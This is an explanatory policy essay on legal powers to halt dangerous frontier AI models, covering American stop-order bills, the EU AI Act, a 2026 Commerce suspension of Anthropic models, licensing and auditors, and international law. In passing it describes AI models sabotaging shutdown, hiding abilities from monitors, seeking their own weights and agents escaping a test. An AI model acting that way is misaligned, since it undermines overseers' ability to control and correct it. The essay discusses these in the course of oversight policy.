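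The order could be limited to some activities. In the release case, the Secretary could forbid release until the filters and security were ready but let staff keep testing the model. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer can apply for that at any time. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, so applying is the faster route for managers who finish the safeguards.

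The bill doesn't define the "adequate evidence" that the Secretary must show at the hearing, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on immediate orders set a low standard for it by contrasting it with "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The Secretary, who issues the order, can also appoint the hearing officer, who is the first person to review it.

A developer that loses can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. No court can review a provisional order before a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days on weak evidence and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court, unless the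 developer brought a constitutional challenge.

At up to $10 million per violation per day, defying an order for three months could cost about $900 million. That is more than the head start was worth in any of the earlier examples, and the Secretary would almost certainly notice the breach. The attorney general could also ask the court to enforce the order, and the court would have to agree without the proof of irreparable harm that *Winter* requires. Anyone who wilfully defied the order, or directed someone else to violate it, could face up to ten years in prison. Most disputes about what the violator knew would disappear, since the order names the model and describes the danger.

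Section 8 covers development and internal use as well as release. An order would also apply to versions the developer makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without that rule, the managers could train a near-copy on the suspended model's answers and release it under another name.

An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model's weights could keep running them, so an order does little to stop a model with public weights unless it comes before the weights are published.

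### Other officials and other triggers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consultation with the Commerce Department and the intelligence services. Developers would have to maintain the technical means to cut off users or shut a model down. The Secretary could order them to use those means only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of incident count:

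- a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that nobody intended, such as getting access to its own weights.

The bill therefore couldn't stop the managers in the release case, where the danger is a customer with a pathogen, because Homeland Security couldn't act until ten people had died. The bill is better suited to a model that resists control, because three of the four triggers require no injury.

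It is less clear whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which no longer describes a test whose agents are loose on the internet. But a company's lawyers would argue that it was still "structured testing". The bill does not define that term, though one more sentence could settle the point.

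A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. American aviation law sets the same time limits. A pilot or airline that receives an emergency order from the Federal Aviation Administration has 48 hours to challenge the claim of an emergency, but a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, answers within five days. Both AI bills would be fairer with an independent reviewer like this, and five days seems a much better limit than the FRONTIER Act's 30.

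Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses faces the same fine as for other breaches. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers adequate safeguards, it can make those commitments binding and close the matter. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since August 2026 and does not appear to have recalled a model.

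| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | EU AI Act (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| When | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | After a covered incident | When the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Can it stop purely internal use? | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not, as the power concerns models on the market |
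| First review | A hearing inside the Commerce Department | A petition to the same Secretary | The EU's courts |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison if wilful | Up to $20 million per day | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge decide, at the Commerce Department's request, whether to stop a model. The company had earlier argued, on June 10, 2026, that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026). Anthropic listed biological weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control and dangerous automated research among those risks.

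Anthropic is also a company that such a law would regulate. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares and was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. A developer on bad terms with the administration has an obvious reason to want stop orders to require a judge's approval. Anthropic would also gain if the law stopped competitors from releasing models without the safeguards it pays for itself. These interests do not make the idea a bad one. Judges can grant temporary orders within hours, so requiring their approval need not cause much delay, and the law could let an official stop a model without it for the first two or three days.

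Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that any such power would work. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill quickly enough against cyber intrusions. Thierer is probably right about fast attacks, since OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only afterwards. But a person building a pathogen with a model's help needs months, so an order on the tenth day could still stop that. Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and do no more. Any minimum standard carries that risk, which is a reason to let officials raise the minimum.

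Both American bills were still in House committees in late November. Representative Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's sponsor, wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3. Jay Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, he and the bill's other sponsor, Lori Trahan, seem increasingly divided. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws in force, but no text has followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan's version may have a better chance in the next Congress than the original has in this one.

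The Senate has no close equivalent. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July 21, would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary incident-reporting system, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The suspension of June 2026

The United States has already stopped a frontier model without any of these laws. On June 12, two days after Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. An online service can't easily check its users' citizenship, and the Institute for Law & AI considers the order to have been in practice a mandate to withdraw all public access.

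The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to the legal analysis site Just Security. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic, which said the government was concerned about reported methods of bypassing the models' safeguards. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found such a method. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

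Anthropic called the order an "export controls directive". Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export control laws, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended rules about transferring sensitive technology to cover people who were merely using a model. Export law lets the government treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but it is much more doubtful that answering a foreigner's question releases the technology behind the answer.

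Export law was attractive because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual federal rules on hearings and judicial review. Anthropic therefore had no clear right to notice or a hearing before the order took effect. But the law fitted the problem badly, because the order on its face covered only foreigners, and if criminals could bypass the safeguards, American criminals could do it as easily as foreign ones.

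Members of Congress from both parties, including Lieu and Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick asking what risk justified the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued, and Anthropic's experts met officials. On June 30, after the models had been off for eighteen days, the Commerce Department lifted the controls but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

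The order was not a response to a knowing crossing, because the government had set no threshold for how well a model's safeguards must resist a bypass, and Anthropic couldn't have known it was over one. If Commerce had published a rule in the spring requiring models with strong hacking abilities to withstand a named set of bypass attempts, Anthropic could have run the test before release, and a second laboratory could have checked Amazon's finding against it. Anthropic also claimed that other models had the same weaknesses. Under such a rule, that claim would have led either to orders for the other developers or to no order for Anthropic.

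The FRONTIER Act would have improved only some of this. Commerce would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to repair the safeguards before issuing the order, or explain in writing why it couldn't wait. Congress would have had a copy of the order by June 15 and would not have needed to write asking for the reasons. The order would have listed the conditions for lifting it. A second order would have needed materially different facts, so Commerce could not have used the same complaint again.

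The right to a hearing would probably have changed little. Even if Anthropic had asked for one on June 12, the decision could have come as late as July 12, almost two weeks after the models came back. An application to lift the order would have been quicker, with an answer due by June 26. The public might not have learned more in June either, because the bill requires Commerce to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

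The rule meant to prevent a repeat also has a gap. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not cover an official who gave another ground, such as ordinary export control, and if an official gave no ground, as in June, the company would have to prove the real motive in court. Congress could close most of this gap by applying the rule to any federal order that takes a frontier model away from the public, whatever the stated reason.

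In the same month, the administration made an even less formal intervention, asking OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The government needs no evidence to make such a request, and the company has no order to appeal, though it might find the request hard to refuse when a competitor has just lost two models.

### Permission first

The Institute for Law & AI called the June order a "de facto licensing regime" because Anthropic needed approval before foreigners could use its models again. Under a real licensing regime, every developer would know in advance what it had to prove.

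Nuclear power and medicines are the usual precedents. Nobody in the United States may run a commercial reactor without a licence or sell a new drug without approval. In both industries, one mistake can hurt more people than the company could compensate, and the company knows far more about its product than any official. Making the company prove that it should receive a licence or approval forces it to disclose what it knows.

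Requiring a licence would help with the problem, described earlier, of developers that gain by never running a test. A developer that skipped the test would have no test results to show the agency, so it couldn't release the model.

Under a 1938 American law, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the market only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thousands of children in other countries were born with missing or malformed limbs before the link to the drug became clear. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve every new drug before it could be sold, so a drug could no longer reach the market because the agency had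 missed a deadline.

Emergency powers are still needed after a drug is approved. If an approved drug is an "imminent hazard", the health secretary can suspend it before any hearing. A secretary did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA's regulations allow the secretary to declare such a hazard at any point in a chain of events that may end in harm, without waiting for the injury. The FRONTIER Act could borrow that wording to settle whether "imminent" describes the risk or the disaster.

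The analogy with medicines is limited because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, and an agency can compare the results with a control group. Most AI tests measure what a model can do, so the agency would have to guess how people will use it. No developer could prove that a model is safe against every misuse. A workable licence would therefore require something the developer can show, such as a test result below a named threshold or, above that threshold, working safeguards.

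The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the best-known bill of this kind, but it would not require a licence. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, but they would not have to pass. In the release case, the managers could submit the model, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day without breaking this law. However, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. In 2023, the two senators had proposed a licensing system run by an independent body.

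The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also go further for ordinary frontier models. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act's definition and is probably low enough to include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Once reviews began, every large model would need something like a licence. Developers couldn't control the length of the pause, which would depend on how quickly the government set up the new agency.

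### Taking a licence away

A licence also gives the government a sanction it lacks today. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI efforts and be able to take the licence away.

A company that loses its licence loses the profit it would have made under it, so the penalty grows with the business. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit from its models. Suspending all of them for 37 days would cost it just over $1 billion, enough to deter the early release in the example about fines.

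Federal law already treats knowing breaches differently when an agency withdraws a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires the agency to first give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the breach was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A developer whose model had hidden its abilities would get that chance unless the danger was urgent. The managers in the release case probably would not, because they knew the safeguards were missing when they went ahead.

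The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this power without waiting for an accident. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, though nobody had been injured. The plant stayed closed for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. Roughly the same response would suit a developer that ignores its own red lines, because the shutdown lasted until the company had fixed the cause rather than for a set period.

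An agency might never suspend a developer's licence if doing so would hurt the hospitals, banks and government departments that build their work on the developer's models, and the developer would know that. The agency needs smaller steps, such as forbidding new releases or the next training run while existing models keep working. In the release case, it could withdraw permission for the new model and leave the older ones alone. The new model would have few customers in the first weeks, which is another reason to act early.

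### Capture, delay and incumbents

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A licensing agency for frontier AI would deal with perhaps a dozen developers, depend on them for technical knowledge and lose staff to them because they pay several times as much. The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed it, until Congress divided those jobs between two agencies in the 1970s. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because it exists largely to promote American business. Having a separate safety agency issue licences would remove that conflict, but higher industry salaries would still attract its staff.

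An agency might also serve the president's interests. A developer that needs permission for each release has good reason to avoid offending whoever grants it. The Institute for Law & AI complains that much commentary on the June order turned into speculation about the administration's motives. Anthropic was suing another part of the government at the time. Nobody has shown that the order was retaliation, but without published reasons outsiders could not rule it out. Licensing would make this problem permanent unless the agency had to apply published criteria, give reasons for refusing and defend them in court.

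Delay is a more practical objection. A standard FDA drug review takes about ten months. If a review of that length had begun when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it would have ended in December, three months after the company released the much more capable Astra. Reason similarly blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

A deadline for decisions would limit delays, but the 1938 drug law shows the danger of treating silence as approval. It would be better to require permission only for models that reach a published capability threshold and let the rest go on sale at once. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily up to 30 days before they go to trusted partners. A compulsory review of that length seems tolerable for a few models a year, given that OpenAI stayed in business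 after choosing to halt one kind of training for two weeks.

Licensing might also protect the companies that already have licences. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a paper Bogen co-wrote in September warns of capture and "regulatory moats". Bogen works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Large developers can support strict rules partly because they can afford them. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 10% to the cost of a newcomer's $100 million training run, but only 0.1% to the expenses of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI.

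A tenth is still small compared with the cost of the computers, which does far more to keep newcomers out. The risk of being refused a licence probably deters investors more. Under the older American system, a utility applied to operate its reactor only after building it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service, because local officials would not take part in evacuation plans. Since 1989 a company has been able to get a combined licence before construction starts. An AI agency could likewise tell a developer before training which test the finished model will face and which safeguards will be enough for each result.

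Instead of exempting small companies, the agency could charge them less and pay for their tests.

### Licensing the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require licences for outside auditors of frontier developers, called "independent verification organizations", but not for developers or models. A company with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an auditor. The auditor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough, recommend corrections, and then give an opinion on the company's reply.

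The auditor could not forbid a release, but if it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order. For lesser failings, the government has fewer options. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill and developed the idea of licensed verifiers, wants the bill to give officials ways to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Bogen likewise argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools.

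In the release case, a developer's licence would therefore keep the model in the laboratory until the filters work, whereas the FRONTIER Act would not prevent a release in the same week as a negative audit. The auditor's report would make it easy to prove that the managers knew their safeguards were inadequate, because they would have received that finding in writing, but somebody would still have to order them to stop.

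Fathom argues that the government should license auditors because testing methods change too fast to write into a statute. Each auditor would submit its own testing plan, and several would compete. The government could revoke a licence if an auditor misdescribed its methods, let them become obsolete or lost its independence. It could also revoke a licence if models the auditor had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the auditor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it, an exception that gives auditors a reason to report problems in writing.

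The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen collected $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules would probably prevent the consulting payments, but auditors would still want to be rehired. Competition among auditors could make them more lenient if developers prefer the most lenient one.

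Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, but auditors hired by the company they audit have the same incentive to report favourably. The Commerce Department could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, and the bill already lets it order a fresh assessment to check another auditor's findings.

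The threat of revocation is also nearly all that would keep auditors honest, because the bill would protect them from lawsuits over any catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct, which the bill defines by reference to a law that shields vaccine makers in emergencies. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence that the auditor acted intentionally "to achieve a wrongful purpose", knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious danger. An auditor that knowingly approved a model above the threshold merely to keep a client could argue that it had no wrongful purpose.

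It is reasonable to give auditors some protection from liability, because no auditing firm could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and few would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a cap on damages for honest mistakes would be enough. An auditor that knowingly hides the crossing of a red line deserves no more protection than the developer that crossed it.

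## Holding states to account

Every tool described so far depends on a court or agency with power over the developer. If the developer's own government wants the model released, or has built the model itself, those tools will not stop it. Other states then have to rely on international law, and no treaty now sets general catastrophic-risk thresholds for AI.

Existing treaties cover small parts of the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons made by any method and requires its members to prevent anyone on their territory from making them. A government that knowingly let the managers in the release case go ahead might break that duty if a customer in the same country then made a pathogen. But the convention has no inspectors and no rule about what an AI model may do. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights,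 democracy and the rule of law.

### The Global Call and its deadline

Scientists proposed international red lines first. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Their other lines concerned seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving developers or regulators. The cyberattack line covers the ability to attack, whether or not it is used, so OpenAI's Astra has probably crossed it. That had no legal consequence because no government had adopted it.

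In September 2025, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, calling on governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples but left scientists and diplomats to decide the exact lines. They expect national governments to license developers and punish violations, while an international body checks compliance.

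The organisers also said that progress by the deadline would mean either the General Assembly beginning a resolution that invites negotiations or a group of willing states launching negotiations for a binding treaty. With less than four weeks left, there is no public sign of either, although governments have issued several declarations.

The closest proposal to a mechanism for holding states to account is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on September 21. Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first 22 signatories.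 By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The Paris Call of November 9 deals more directly with accountability. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to create ways to interrupt their models. But the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes.

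Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, ended a summit in Bridgetown by asking states to develop a common framework within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls this a political appeal and says it found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but President Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

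Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline, and the organisers have adjusted their demands. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and other groups ask governments to start negotiating thresholds now and to limit self-improving AI in the meantime. Negotiations could take a long time, partly because governments disagree about which risks matter most (Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*). The UN has discussed autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject, since 2013, and those talks will now run until 2028.

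### What a state has to prevent

A state that has signed no agreement on AI can still break international law over AI, because customary law also applies. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. One of these rules, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states.

A state's duty to prevent cross-border harm extends to harm caused by private companies. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland across the border in Washington state. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered it to pay, although a private company owned the smelter. In 1941 the tribunal also set limits on how much sulphur the smelter could emit.

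*Corfu Channel* (1949) shows how a court can establish what a state knew. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing, and Albania had not warned the ships. In a 2007 case about the Bosnian genocide, the same court asked whether the state knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk. If judges took the same approach to AI, a government couldn't avoid responsibility by not reading a developer's test report.

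A government can meet its duty of due diligence even if its efforts fail. If it inspected a developer and ordered sensible tests, it would have done its duty even if the model had hidden its abilities. It would have failed in that duty if it had the test report from the release case and the power to stop the release but did nothing. Stop-order laws such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore make it harder for a government to argue that it could not have acted.

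The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on cross-border harm in 2001 that also cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic would fit, though it would probably fail the American test for a preliminary injunction. But the articles cover only harm with physical consequences, so they probably exclude stolen data.

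The timing is a bigger problem. In the Bosnian case, the court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. If that reasoning applies to AI, other states would have no claim in the first weeks of the release case, before anyone has died. They might still have a claim that the state failed to take precautions. In 2015 the court ruled that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside the Nicaraguan border without first assessing its environmental impact. It ruled this way even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, but the only remedy was the ruling itself. By analogy, a state that allowed a dangerous release without any assessment would be in breach at once, but no court has extended the duty to AI.

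California's allegation that OpenAI's agents took data from Australian government websites in June 2026 could test these rules. If the allegation is true, an Australian claim against the United States would depend on what American officials knew or should have known. They could plausibly say they did not know of the risk in June. That would be harder to argue if the same thing happened now, because OpenAI has since reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, and international law treats a state-level official as part of the national government. Australia would also have to show serious harm. Even then, there might be no court to hear the claim, because the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent and the United States does not accept its jurisdiction in general.

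### When a company's act is the state's own

A state is directly responsible for a company's conduct only if international law attributes that conduct to the state. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001) set out the main rules. Courts treat most of the Articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

| Article | The conduct counts as the state's if | Example |
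|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state body does it | A military laboratory trains and releases the model |
| 5 | The law gives the company governmental powers, and it is using them | A company uses legal powers of surveillance to run an AI policing system |
| 8 | The state instructs, directs or controls the conduct | Officials order the managers to release the model before the filters are ready |
| 11 | The state adopts the conduct as its own | A government endorses a company's hack and helps it continue |

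Under Article 8, a state is not responsible for a group's conduct merely because it supplied money and equipment. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the contras' own violations were not acts of the United States, because it had not controlled the operations in which they occurred. Giving a developer subsidies, cheap electricity and defence contracts would therefore not automatically make a government responsible for the developer's releases, and neither would owning the company.

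A state can become responsible for the acts of private people by endorsing them afterwards. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it did treat the continuing occupation as Iran's act after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it.

Most frontier developers are private companies that decide for themselves when to release a model. Other states will therefore usually have a stronger case arguing that a government failed to exercise due diligence than arguing that the release was the government's own act. In either case, the responsible state must stop the breach and repair the harm.

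### Countermeasures, step by step

If the responsible state refuses, an injured state can sometimes break one of its own obligations in response. Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, sign a treaty under which neither will let a developer release a model above a bioweapons threshold until its filters work. Northland's government reads the test report from the release case and allows the release. Southland wants to respond by suspending a trade agreement that gives Northland's cars low tariffs. Under Articles 49 to 54, it has to proceed as follows:

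1. **Establish a breach.** Northland must actually have broken the treaty. If Southland is mistaken, even honestly, its own tariff increase is the unlawful act.
2. **Demand compliance.** Southland must ask Northland to stop the release and repair any harm.
3. **Give notice and offer to negotiate.** Southland can skip this step for urgent measures that it needs to protect its rights.
4. **Choose a permitted measure.** It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or arrest Northland's diplomats.
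5. **Keep it proportionate.** The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of how serious the breach is and which rights are at stake.
6. **Keep it reversible.** As far as possible, Southland must be able to resume its obligations later, so it should suspend the trade agreement, not destroy Northland's property.
7. **Stop in time.** Southland must end the measure when Northland complies. It must also suspend the measure if the breach has stopped and a court with power to bind both sides is hearing the dispute.

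International courts enforce these limits. Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate, although Hungary had broken the agreement first.

Southland might instead be able to hack the model, since several governments accept that a cyber operation short of force can be a countermeasure. Blocking access to the model for a week might qualify, because Southland could restore access afterwards. Deleting the only copy of the weights would be much harder to justify, and blowing up the data centre would be a use of force.

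Southland might be able to hold the state in breach to account before anyone dies. Under Article 42, every other member of a treaty counts as injured if the breach radically changes the position of them all. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example, since each member restrains itself only because the rest do. A red-lines treaty would probably work the same way, but its drafters should settle the question in the text. Article 54 leaves open whether states that are not injured can take countermeasures.

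States also have two other kinds of response, which follow different rules:

| | Countermeasure | Unfriendly but lawful act | Security Council sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Suspending a trade agreement | Refusing to export AI chips | A ban on selling weapons to a state |
| Prior breach needed? | Yes | No | No, but the Council must find a threat to peace |
| Who decides? | The injured state | Any state | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto |
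| Main limit | Proportionality, and no force | The state's other treaties | The veto |

The unfriendly acts are the most practical option at present. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 without having to prove that China broke any rule. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also relied on export-control law. French President Emmanuel Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreement with the Paris Call's principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a condition would also be lawful unless a trade treaty guarantees the access.

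Small states have less to withhold. Mottley told the Bridgetown summit that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that Barbados should be able to switch off any AI it buys. A purchase contract could give Barbados that power, but a large developer could refuse to sell on those terms, and no contract with Barbados would cover an agent attacking from abroad.

Security Council sanctions bind every UN member, so they could be much stronger. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can both veto them.

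### Iran and the 3.67% limit

Iran openly crossed a numerical red line in the dispute over its nuclear program. Most reactors use uranium that is less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. In a July 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years and to keep its stockpile small. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

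Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit Iran's enrichment plants daily. They used seals, cameras and online enrichment monitors, and took samples for laboratory testing. As a result, the parties rarely disagreed about how far Iran had enriched its uranium.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal and restores its own sanctions, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance |
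| July 2019 | Iran announces that it will exceed 3.67%, and inspectors measure about 4.5% |
| January 2020 | Britain, France and Germany start the deal's dispute procedure |
| January 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 20% |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60% |
| June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites |
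| August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany start the process for restoring UN sanctions |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |

Iran clearly knew it was exceeding the nuclear deal's limits, because it announced this in advance. The dispute was over whether it had an excuse. Iran maintained that it could reduce its commitments because the United States had abandoned the deal first. The United States regarded the deal as political commitments, not a treaty, which made countermeasures poorly suited to the case, since a state can use them only against a breach of a legal obligation.

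Intent was still hard to establish on one occasion, in early 2023, when inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7% at an underground plant in Iran. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and even an excellent measurement could not show whether anyone had meant to produce the particles.

The June 2025 finding instead concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to co-operate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) reproduces an IAEA report that dates the finding to June 12. Israel's attacks began the next day. The agency withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation.

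Russia and China could normally have vetoed new UN sanctions against Iran. But the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal let any participant report "significant non-performance", after which the old UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning. On September 19, 2025, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned. Russia and China still refuse to recognise their return.

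The clause worked slowly, as UN sanctions returned more than six years after Iran first exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit. By June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to an IAEA estimate in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Nobody outside Iran can now verify where that uranium is. A second war, which began in February 2026, further damaged nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over access to the sites bombed in 2025. The lack of access is not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium, but the attacks and Iran's response ended much of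 the monitoring that had made the limit enforceable.

### What AI lacks

AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment percentage. Two competent laboratories can test the same uranium sample and get nearly the same answer, but AI test results depend on budgets, tools and wording. Foreign inspectors also have no right to enter a frontier developer's premises. METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence only because the company invited it.

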